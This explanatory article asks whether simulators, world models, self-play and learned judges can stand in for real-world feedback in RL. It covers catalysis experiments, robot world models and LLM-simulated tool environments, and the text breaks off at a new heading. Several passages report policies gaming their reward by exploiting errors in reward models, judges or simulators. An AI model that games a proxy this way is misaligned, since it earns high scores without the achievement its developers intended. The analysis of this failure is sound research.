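# Can simulators, self-play and learned judges replace real-world feedback in training AI?

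## What real-world feedback is, and what it would mean to replace it

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces outputs, some source of feedback scores each one, and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Real-world feedback is a score that comes from the thing the developers care about, such as a physical trial, an experiment, a user's reaction, an event that has occurred, or an expert's verdict. It is often slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, so developers also train on signals that are easier to get, from simulators, games that a system plays against itself, and models that grade other models.

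### An example from catalysis

A catalyst is a material that speeds up a chemical reaction or steers it towards one product. In *Reaction-network reasoning with frontier models for experimentally confirmed catalyst-selectivity hypotheses*, Choudhury, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into acetate. The model worked from a map of possible reactions, with 32 intermediate substances and 41 elementary steps. It discarded two designs that improved single steps but not the whole route, and produced a set of design rules, one of which was to place a controlled amount of iron beside copper-rich regions. The rules gave no ratio of copper to iron. The team made copper-iron oxides in varying proportions, and one with equal parts of the two metals was about three times as selective for acetate as copper-rich comparison samples.

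The study used GPT-5.4 unmodified. Suppose a developer instead wanted to train a model to propose better catalysts, and each proposal took a day to make and test in the laboratory. The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that turns situations (here, a request for a catalyst) into actions or answers (a recipe). The *reward* is the number the training procedure receives for each recipe, such as the measured selectivity. Each round of making and testing is a *real query*, one request for real-world feedback, which takes money or time or carries risk. A *proxy* is any less expensive, faster or safer signal that replaces real-world feedback, such as a computed energy or another model's grade for the recipe.

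A day per query is a round figure, and automation can lower it a lot. *Fully automated and high-fidelity robotic platform enabling accelerated discovery of nanocatalysts* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports about three samples a day for manual testing and nearly 100 measurements a day for a two-armed robot. The robot ran an easy benchmark reaction with a clear optical signal, and people had prepared the catalyst powders beforehand. On a harder problem, a fuel-cell catalyst, the CRESt platform at MIT explored more than 900 chemistries over three months and ran 3,500 tests, according to MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*.

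Candidates are far easier to propose than to test. *Autocata* (2026), a system for screening catalysts, generated about 790,000 structures just to check how well its generating models worked. Reinforcement learning on language models requires scores on an even larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers. Testing that many catalyst recipes would take about 14,600 years at one a day, or about 146 years at the robot's rate of 100 a day. A catalyst project would choose a method that needs fewer tests, but the difference in speed explains why nobody trains this way on laboratory results alone.

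Real-world feedback also contains errors. Kang and colleagues tested one commercial catalyst 24 times by hand and 24 times by robot. The average conversion, the share of the starting material that had reacted, was 75.9% by hand and 68.4% by robot, with standard deviations of 6.7 and 4.1 points. More repeats would make each average more precise, but they would not remove the difference between the two procedures. Expert judgments contain errors too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that about 20% of the labels in the PRM800K dataset are wrong, even though well-trained annotators labelled it carefully.

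### How a reward changes a policy

A language model gives every possible answer some probability. Training draws a sample of answers, obtains a reward for each, and changes the model's parameters so that high-reward answers become more likely and low-reward answers less likely. It then repeats the process with a new sample from the changed model. The update uses only the reward, not how it was produced, so the reward can come from a proxy as easily as from a laboratory. For the same reason, a wrong reward changes the model as much as a correct one. *DeepSeekMath* describes the training methods of its time as relying fully on the reward signal, even though nobody can ensure that the signal is reliable on complex tasks.

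Best-of-n selection uses scores without any training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines it as sampling n candidate answers from a model and keeping the one that a learned reward model scores highest. A chemist who computes a score for a thousand recipes and makes only the top one does much the same thing. If the score is wrong, the chemist loses a day in the laboratory but the model that proposed the recipe is unchanged, whereas training on that score would build the error into the policy.

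Many of the experiments in this field use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Two further terms limit the size of each update and penalise drift from a reference copy of the model.

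If four answers in a group of 16 are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The formula also determines which errors in a proxy matter. A judge that scores every answer two points too high does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the excess, but one that ranks the answers wrongly does. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a tiny difference in scores. For example, fifteen scores of 7.0 and one of 7.1 yield the same advantages as fifteen scores of 0 and one of 1.

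### Where each kind of feedback gets its information

Sources of feedback fall roughly on a spectrum, from rules that determine the score to models that assign it using patterns learned from earlier judgments.

An *exact checker* decides correctness by rule. Examples are the rules of Go, a proof checker and a program interpreter. Their information comes from the definition of success itself. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a program compared the final answer to each mathematics problem with the known answer, and a compiler ran submitted code against test cases. People had to supply those answers and test cases beforehand. A checker that runs ten tests establishes only that the code passes those tests. How much this shows about whether the code does what its user wanted depends on who wrote the tests.

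Rule-based checks can also cover only part of what matters. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) describes a model that writes crystal structures as text files and is trained with GRPO on four computed checks: whether the file parses, the structure is valid, the composition is consistent, and the geometry is physically plausible. A structure that passes all four may still not work as a catalyst.

Physical simulators get their information from scientific laws and measured constants. Those for catalysis usually use density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the energy of a material from the behaviour of its electrons. Such simulators can supply rewards as well as predictions. In *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (2026), a system of AI agents learns which workflow strategy to use, from cautious to exploratory, from the reward it earns at the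 end of each run. With all its learning components switched on, the system produced a reasonable reaction barrier (the energy that a reaction must overcome) in 65% of runs. These barriers were calculated, and laboratory measurements could still differ from them.

A world model is a simulator that developers train on data instead of writing by hand, so its information comes from records of past events. *RSI-Anything* (2026) includes one for chemistry, built on a model pretrained on reactions, which predicts the yield of a given action. Other learned models imitate a simulator, such as DFT, rather than the laboratory. *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)* (Abed, Kim and colleagues, 2024) computed how strongly six molecular fragments stick to the surfaces of 19,406 materials. This took 685 million AI-accelerated relaxations, calculations in which the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement,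 and about 20 million DFT calculations. The project also made 572 samples and prepared 441 electrodes for testing. A model that imitates DFT has the approximations of DFT and adds its own errors. Choudhury and colleagues left such models out of their system because they make severe errors at electrochemical interfaces, which lie outside their training data.

Learned judges are the substitute furthest from real-world feedback. A judge is a model that grades outputs, either a reward model, which returns only a score, or a language model prompted for a verdict. It relies on what it read in training and on the verdicts its developers fitted it to, which need not come from people. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek asked its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference. A policy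 trained on this reward learns what DeepSeek-V3 prefers, and only feedback from users can show whether they prefer the same thing.

In self-play, a copy of the system, or a model training alongside it, acts as its opponent or sets its tasks. Self-play has no position of its own on the line because it supplies only opponents and tasks, and feedback on the results still has to come from one of the sources above.

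### Two meanings of "substitute"

A claim that a proxy can substitute for real-world feedback can mean *full replacement*, where the policy reaches the wanted performance without any real queries during training, or a *saving*, where training still uses real queries but needs fewer of them for the same result. Evidence for a saving is not evidence for full replacement, but people often confuse the two when they argue about simulators. Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, traces some of the confusion to a related difference, between simulators that produce the final policy and cruder ones that only help to debug a training procedure before it is used on real data.

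DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes close to full replacement on mathematics. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training without human graders. This worked because matching the known answer was very nearly what the developers cared about, and because people had already worked out the answers. Full replacement therefore means making no real queries during training. It still relies on the earlier human work that went into the checker, the simulator or the judge, and a developer who trains entirely on a proxy needs some real queries afterwards to find out whether the policy works.

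Flex-Cat, an automated laboratory at North Carolina State University, is designed to find catalysts with fewer experiments. A statistical model fitted to the results so far picks the next experiments, and the laboratory runs them and updates the model. According to NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026), the system ran 680 experiments with 16 ligands, molecules that tune a rhodium catalyst, and found combinations that raised the catalyst's activity more than 2.5-fold. The model is a proxy for real experiments, but the laboratory uses it only to choose what to test, and judges the catalysts by results from a reactor. The announcement does not give the number of experiments that a search without the model would need to find the same catalysts, so the saving cannot be calculated from it.

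### Three tests for a proxy

The obvious way to check any proxy is to collect outputs of the kind the policy already produces, score them with both the proxy and a trusted source, and compare the scores. A proxy's accuracy can differ even between similar problems. Abed and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the voltage of a hydrogen-producing cell from two computed energies. The model ranked platinum near the top of all 19,406 materials, although its training data contained no platinum. This ranking was correct, since chemists already knew platinum to be excellent for this reaction. The same project's predictions correlated less well with experiment for the reduction of carbon dioxide, which is a more complex reaction.

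A proxy also has to stay accurate when a policy trains against it, and accuracy on ordinary outputs does not guarantee this. Suppose one answer in every thousand is worthless but gets a judge's top mark, and the judge grades the rest correctly. On a random sample, the judge is 99.9% accurate. Best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest, has about a 1% chance of drawing such a worthless answer when n = 10. When n = 1,000, the chance is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the worthless answer will tend to win. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a general result in this direction. They show that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n leads to *reward hacking*, high reward without the achievement that the reward was meant to measure, once n is large.

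Training exploits a proxy's errors more than selection does, because each update makes the mistakes that scored well more common in the next sample. Training so hard against a proxy that its score rises while true performance falls is called *overoptimisation*. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a score with judges that give the score at once. After fine-tuning, the two kinds differed much less in their agreement with a stronger model that served as the gold standard, the signal treated as the truth, but the policies trained against them turned out very differently. DeepSeek had already drawn a similar practical conclusion. It used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, and in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1 it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of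 1,700 steps.

The remaining test is whether the proxy has access to the fact in question. Abed and colleagues point out that chemists cannot read a catalyst's selectivity directly from the energies they commonly compute. Kang and colleagues list influences that calculations often miss, including surface impurities and changes in the catalyst's structure. If two samples have identical computed energies and differ only in their impurities, any proxy given only the energies must score them the same, however large the model or long its training. A language model likewise lacks facts about events after its training data ends, unless someone supplies them. More data of the same kind may improve a proxy that is merely inaccurate, but one that lacks the deciding fact needs a new input, which for the two samples means a measurement of their impurities.

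## Physical simulators and learned world models

A simulator takes a situation and an action and predicts what would happen next. Engineers either write it by hand or train it on recordings, as they do with a world model. In both cases, how useful it is for training depends on how its errors affect the policy.

### The training loop

Suppose a developer wants a robot arm to push a mug to the centre of a table. The developer builds a simulator of the arm, the mug and the table, and trains a policy in it until the simulated mug stops in the right place. The developer then runs the policy on the real arm. If the real table has more friction than the simulated one, the mug stops short. The developer records how far it travelled, corrects the friction in the simulator, and trains the policy again. A developer using a learned world model follows the same steps, but corrects the model by training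 it further on the new recordings.

New recordings are more useful than the same number of old ones because they show the situations the current policy gets into. An improved policy may push the mug faster or from another side, and the earlier recordings may contain nothing similar.

Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990) was an early system that learned from both real and simulated steps. After each real step, Dyna learned from the result and updated its model of the environment. It then used the model to simulate extra steps from situations it had already visited and learned from those too, so one real step could support many updates.

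### How far small errors can add up

Each simulated step contains some error, and over a long task the errors accumulate. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, puts a limit on the total. It takes one fixed policy and compares its *value* in the simulator with its value in reality. The value is the sum of the rewards the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the lemma in this form:

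value error ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.
- R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The smallest is 0.
- ε_R is the largest error in the simulator's reward, over all situations and actions.
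- ε_P is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next situation. For a given situation and action, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities.

Suppose that γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and the simulator's rewards are exact (ε_R = 0). Suppose also that ε_P = 0.01, which means that the simulator assigns 0.5% of the probability to the wrong next situations at every step. A policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The lemma allows an error of 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, almost half of that value.

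The true worst case is somewhat milder. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof counts a fresh error at every step, even for probability that the simulator has already misplaced. They derive an exact limit, which for R_max = 1 is

value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

In the example the limit is 33.1, and a very simple system reaches it. A real machine earns 1 point at every step forever, but its simulator gives it a 0.5% chance per step of breaking down permanently. The real machine is worth 100 and the simulated one 66.9, a difference of 33.1. The limit also applies when the real machine can break down and the simulator leaves this out, which is the more dangerous mistake for a developer.

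Long tasks do most of the damage. The figures below follow from the two formulas with ε_P = 0.01 and exact rewards.

| γ | Steps that matter | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma's limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

At γ = 0.999, the original limit is larger than the whole scale, so it rules out no possible error. The exact limit still allows an error of up to 83%.

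Training in a simulator may produce a policy that does best there but not in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the maximum error in the simulator's estimate for a single policy, because the simulator may both overestimate the policy it produces and underestimate a better one.

Results in practice are often much better than these limits. One reason is that ε_P is the error in the worst situation anywhere, which a policy may never reach. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the situations and actions the policy encounters in the model. A simulator that predicts spills badly can be good enough for a policy that never tips the mug. The worst case also requires errors that all push in the same direction and are never corrected, as with the machine that breaks down for good.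 Many real errors partly cancel, and a policy that observes the mug again after each push can compensate for a bad prediction. Finally, choosing between policies requires only their order, so a simulator that scores every policy 20 points too low still ranks the best one first.

### Short rollouts

A *rollout* is a sequence of steps that a policy takes, in reality or in a simulator. Errors grow with the length of a simulated rollout, so one remedy is to keep it short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this with *branched rollouts*. Its method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), picks a situation from the recorded real data, runs the current policy from there for k steps in a learned model, and trains the policy on the result. Dyna's simulated steps are the special case k = 1.

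Janner and colleagues also worked out when this should help. Let ε_π measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model's error under the current policy. With its terms collected, their guarantee is

real return ≥ simulated return − 2R_max [ε_π γᵏ/(1 − γ)² + k ε_m/(1 − γ)]

The first term in the brackets is the penalty for starting from situations that an older policy reached, and it shrinks as k grows. The second is the penalty for the model's errors, which grows with every simulated step. Going from k to k + 1 steps improves the guarantee if ε_π γᵏ is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and a model error half as large as the change in the policy, the best length is 69 steps. If the model error is 90% as large, the best length is 11, and if the two are equal, it is zero, which means not using the model at all.

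An earlier version of the guarantee always recommended k = 0, because it assumed that the model's error would grow quickly as the policy changed. The team measured that growth by training models on data from one policy and testing them on later policies. Models with more training data lost accuracy more slowly. The team used this result, along with the theory, to justify using the model.

On a task in which a four-legged figure learns to run, MBPO needed 300,000 environment steps to match what SAC, a strong method that doesn't use a model, achieved in 3 million. On a one-legged hopping task, MBPO did best when its rollouts were lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. The team also ran SAC with as many updates per environment step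 as MBPO but no model data. It learned only slightly faster than usual, so the gain came from the model.

### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Training a policy against a simulator, or any other proxy, makes it encounter more of the errors that increase its reward. If the simulator wrongly lets a gripper hold a mug with one finger, the policy may learn to use only one finger. The simulator's average error over the situations the policy visits then rises, even though the simulator has not changed.

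In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on recordings of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained a policy entirely inside the model. The policy learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing. It scored very well in the model but failed in the actual game, where the monsters fired anyway. Adding randomness to the model's predictions made these movements unreliable at preventing fire, and policies trained in the more random model did better in the actual game.

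*Domain randomisation* applies the same idea to physical simulators, and *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* lists it among the standard variations on training in simulation. The developer trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different values for friction, weight, lighting or motor delay. A policy that works only at one incorrect friction value fails in most versions, so training favours policies that work across the range. This protects only against errors in the quantities the developer varies. If every version leaves out the cable that drags behind the arm, the policy will not learn to cope with it. If the range is too wide, the policy may become slow and cautious to handle conditions that never occur.

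Another remedy is to estimate where the model is unreliable. Developers train several models on different samples of the same data, and the models tend to disagree more where data are scarce. An *uncertainty penalty* subtracts some multiple of this disagreement from the reward, which discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar situations. Janner and colleagues instead drew one of the models at random for each simulated step, so that a policy could not exploit any one model's error for long. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to the model's estimated uncertainty. None of these methods detects a mistake that all the models share, and shared mistakes are likely when the models' training data have the same gap.

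Short rollouts also limit exploitation, because the policy has only a few steps in which to benefit from a model error. On the hopping task, Janner and colleagues found that returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the policy's returns, whereas an exploited model would overestimate them.

### Final policies and trial runs

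The "real" environment in the MBPO experiments was MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The experiments therefore show that a learned model can save steps in MuJoCo, but not how many trials it would save on a physical robot. Nan Jiang's *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* draws a relevant distinction between two jobs for a simulator.

Jiang uses the term *digital twin* for a simulator that produces the final policy. Such a simulator has to be a near-exact replica of the real system. He calls a cruder kind, which captures only the system's essential behaviour, a *vibe simulator*. Developers use a vibe simulator to test their whole procedure, from collecting data to evaluating the result. They then throw away the policy it produces and run the procedure again on real data.

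Jiang came to the distinction while discussing how to optimise a wireless network. He suggested building a simulator first, but his collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. They eventually realised that the collaborator was thinking of a digital twin, while Jiang meant a rough test bed.

Developers can use a digital twin to escape the limits of the real system, for example by running millions of trials when only old records of that system exist. A vibe simulator, however, has to reproduce those limits, or a procedure that cannot work in reality will pass the test. Jiang applies this distinction to Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved a difficult video game by repeatedly resetting the game to earlier positions. Critics called the resets cheating. Jiang considers them legitimate if the research is meant for systems with an accurate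 simulator, but invalid if it is meant for learning directly in a real system, which nobody can reset.

Under this scheme, MuJoCo and similar benchmarks are vibe simulators. Testing methods in one can rule out hopeless ones and give some confidence that others are worth trying, but it does not replace real data for the final policy. Only a digital twin could replace that data, and Jiang expects many systems to remain too hard to simulate accurately for the foreseeable future, particularly those with complicated physics or human psychology. He names generative models, including language models that imitate users, as one possible way forward.

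### Video world models for robots

According to Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), soft materials and liquids are hard to model in a physical simulator, someone has to create a digital version of every object, and making simulated images resemble a robot's camera images can take months of expert work. A video world model avoids much of this difficulty. Given an image of the scene and a series of robot movements, it generates a video of what should happen next.

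Getting enough data to train a world model is difficult because recordings of robots are expensive. For *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead assembled 44,711 hours of first-person video of people handling objects. For comparison, they list 350 hours for DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. Videos of people do not include motor commands, so the team trained a separate network to compress the change between two frames into 32 numbers, and used these in place of the missing command. They then trained the world model further on recordings from the robot they wanted to simulate, using its real commands. A faster version of the model generates about 11 frames a second and stays stable for more than a minute.

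Human video can teach a world model how objects fall, slide and open, but it shows little of what happens when a particular robot makes a mistake. Gao and colleagues report that DreamDojo is weaker on unusual actions such as slapping or fast waving.

### Ranking policies in a world model

The less demanding use of a world model is to compare policies that already exist. Researchers run each policy in the model and on the robot, and check whether the two sets of success rates agree. They usually report the Pearson correlation (r) and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). The correlation is 1 when the predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. To calculate the MMRV, researchers compare each policy with those the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, take the largest real difference in success rate, and average these differences over all the policies.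 If two policies succeed 60% and 50% of the time and the model reverses them, the MMRV is 0.10.

A model can score perfectly on both measures even when its predictions are wrong. If four policies succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and a model predicts 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, then r = 1 and MMRV = 0, although the last prediction is 40 points too low.

Google DeepMind's test of its Veo video model was one of the largest. The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments. The model ranked the versions accurately, but *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports that the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. The team also changed the scenes by adding toys, replacing the background or asking for an unfamiliar object. For the best policy, predicted and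 real success under these changes had a correlation of 0.86, and the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower success the most. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and people scored the videos. In some videos, objects appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

DreamDojo's success rates, by contrast, were often too high when Gao and colleagues tested several training checkpoints of one policy on packing fruit into a bag in 20 scenes. The correlation with real success rates was still 0.995, but checkpoints of a single policy are fairly easy to rank if they differ mainly in how much training they have had.

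Other studies compared more varied policies. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), six general-purpose robot policies each faced the same 90 sessions, and the correlation was 0.983. The world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions. This is less demanding than a closed loop, in which the policy reacts to the generated images and may respond badly to a flaw in one of them. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran policies in a closed loop and found a correlation of 0.88 across different designs, training data and tasks. With its 20 real trials per policy, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 11 points, so chance in the real trials may explain some of the disagreement.

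World models can also rank policies in the wrong order. Many video models generate images by removing noise in several passes, and fewer passes save computing time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies on 17 tasks in five world models. With only two passes, the models trained only to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on the real robot. Models whose internal representation also had to be predictable over time kept the right order. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that a model that ranks familiar policies well may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Training a policy inside the model tends to produce this kind of policy.

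An imperfect world model can still be useful for finding dangers. Google DeepMind's team generated hazardous scenes and watched what the policy did. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary real test, but a hazard that the model fails to show is more serious because no one will think to test it.

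In driving, developers often combine the two kinds of simulator. The same survey describes OmniDreams, a learned model that generates what the car's sensors would see while a conventional simulator called AlpaSim handles the traffic and physics with explicit rules. The survey also lists testing driving policies among the uses of GAIA-3, a driving world model from the company Wayve. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes conventional simulation as substantially predictive of real performance in driving, but still new for robots that learn to manipulate objects.

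### Training policies in a world model

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared training in a world model with training in a physical simulator. The researchers started with a policy that had learned to imitate recorded demonstrations on a small robot arm. One copy then underwent reinforcement learning in a video world model, where the language model GPT-4o judged from each generated video whether the task had succeeded. Another copy trained in SIMPLER, a physical simulator built to resemble the same robot. An automated station then tested the policies on real arms, with five rounds of ten trials for each task.

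| Real success rate | Imitation only | Plus SIMPLER | Plus world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant into the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant into the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

The world model did better on three of the four tasks, even though its training set did not include these tasks and SIMPLER's did. The physical simulator's lead on closing the drawer is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the starting policy so rarely finished a task in SIMPLER that the team had to give it partial rewards there. The result also covers only one type of robot and four simple tasks. Even so, it is direct evidence that training in a learned simulator can improve a real robot's performance, and that the sim-to-real gap (the drop in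 performance when a policy moves from the simulator to the real world) can be smaller for a learned simulator than for a handwritten one.

The reinforcement learning used no new robot trials, but it relied on a lot of earlier real-world data. The starting policy was trained on demonstrations from BridgeData V2, which contains about 60,000 recorded robot attempts, and the world model was trained on a larger collection of robot recordings.

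*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a similar gain. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The improvement was uneven. Success at placing a cup rose from 33.3% to 83.3%, but on Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block, the trained policy still failed about half the time.

The most troublesome error in these models is a false success, a video in which the robot completes a task that it would really have failed. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in both world models it tested than in reality, although it had only five real trials per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect using a physical simulator as the ground truth. In its comparison models, grasps that should have failed often succeeded. A straight line fitted to those models' predictions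 assigns a success rate of 8.7% to a policy that never succeeds. Further training on the consequences of alternative actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

An error of this size may not change a ranking, but it can do a lot of harm in training. World-Gymnast uses GRPO with groups of eight attempts. If all eight would fail in reality but the world model shows one succeeding, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.5 and the others about −0.35, so training pushes the policy towards a failed grasp. A correct simulator would give all eight the same reward, and the group would have no effect. If each failure had an 8.7% chance of looking like a success, about half of all such groups would contain at least one false success. The judge that watches the videos can also make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit those too.

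In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that world models predict success too often because their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on few examples of dropped blocks has little basis for predicting a drop. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds training examples in which the robot almost completes the task and then fails, because video models handle these cases badly. Both systems also use the loop introduced by Dyna, in which they run the current policy, use the recordings to correct the world model, and train the policy again.

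VLAW tested this on tasks that are hard to simulate, such as opening a book, scooping peanuts into a bowl and wiping marks off a whiteboard. The team recorded a limited number of real attempts, including failures, and trained the world model on them. They also trained a judge on the real outcomes, because an off-the-shelf one wasn't accurate enough. The world model then generated many new attempts, the judge selected the successful ones, and the policy learned from these and the successful real attempts. The success rate on the real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and Guo and colleagues credit 11.6 of those points to the generated attempts. The only other examples used to train the policy were the successful real attempts, which suggests that most of the improvement came from real feedback.

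## Language models that stand in for software environments and users

An *agent* is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by searching a database, changing a booking or sending an email. It chooses an action, reads what the tool returns, and chooses the next action. Training an agent with reinforcement learning takes many thousands of tool calls, and something has to return a result for each one. If developers connected the agent to a live service, its practice runs would cancel real bookings and send real emails, so they usually build a *sandbox*, a working copy of the service with made-up data. Engineers have to write the sandbox's tools, fill its database and define how to score each task, and they have to repeat most of this work for each new service. A language model can replace much of this work by generating what each tool would have returned.

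### How a language model plays a tool

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called Simia. The simulating model receives descriptions of the tools, the required reply format, one example of a completed task, and the conversation through the agent's latest action. It then writes the tool's reply. In one example, an airline agent requests a customer's details, which are not in the prompt. The simulator takes what it can from the reservation and makes up an address, a date of birth and a credit card.

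The language model made up the details in that reply instead of looking them up in a database. This does no harm as long as later replies agree with them, because an agent can learn to handle bookings by practising on imaginary customers. But the agent can't learn anything about the airline's actual customers this way, since the simulator's information comes from the tool descriptions, the example, and whatever the language model learned about such systems in training.

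### Training agents on simulated tools

Simia has two training pipelines. One produces examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce given text. It starts from a small set of *trajectories*, records of an agent working on a task, and a language model discards any that are incomplete or illogical. OpenAI's GPT-5 or o4-mini then writes new trajectories modelled on the rest. Each contains the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tool outputs, all written in a single pass. A program repairs formatting errors and removes calls to tools that do not exist, but it does not check whether the outputs make sense. The pipeline turned about 5,000 customer-service trajectories into 90,000, and 76 office tasks into 30,000.

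The other pipeline is for reinforcement learning. o4-mini responds to the agent's tool calls one at a time, then gives a reward of 1 if it judges that the task succeeded and 0 if not.

The main test was τ²-Bench, in which agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop. The table shows the average success rates of two small models.

| Success on τ²-Bench | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
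| Before training | 23.8% | 14.7% |
| After the 5,000 original trajectories | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| After the 90,000 simulated trajectories | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| After further reinforcement learning in the simulator | 51.0% | 42.8% |

A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 58.9% after training only on simulated trajectories. GPT-4o scored 54.2%, and xLAM-2-70B, an open 70-billion-parameter model specialised for using tools, scored 56.3%.

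Much of the advantage in the table could come from having 18 times as much data. Li, Inan and colleagues therefore also compared training on 5,000 simulated trajectories with training on the 5,000 original ones, and the simulated set still gave better results on τ²-Bench. On two other groups of tasks, equal amounts of the two kinds of data gave similar results. Some of the benefit probably comes from imitating stronger models, because GPT-5 and o4-mini generated the agent's actions as well as the tools' replies, and both score far higher on τ²-Bench than the small models trained on their output.

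A reinforcement-learning experiment on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, separates the two effects better because the agent chooses its own actions. The team trained one copy of an agent in the benchmark's own software and another in o4-mini's simulation of it. On tasks involving two applications, success rose from 57.8% to 60.8% with the benchmark's software and to 64.7% with the simulation. On tasks involving three, it rose from 27.3% to 28.6% and 34.5%, respectively. The team attributes the difference to error messages, which were short and fixed in the benchmark's software but explained the problem in the simulation, for example that a meeting clashed with a lunch break. An agent can therefore learn more from a simulator than from the system it imitates, even where the simulator's replies are less accurate. However, nobody tested these agents in a working office.

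Developers can also mix recorded and simulated replies. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with more than 5,000 tools, replaying recorded outputs when available and using a language model to simulate the rest. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-Bench by 8 points over supervised fine-tuning, compared with 2 to 3 points for Simia. The two systems also used different data and rewards, so the replayed outputs may not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding the agent at many points in a conversation could make training unstable, because it amplified noise from the simulated tools and the grading model. They evaluated many detailed criteria but gave the resulting reward at only a few points.

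### How well models predict the next state

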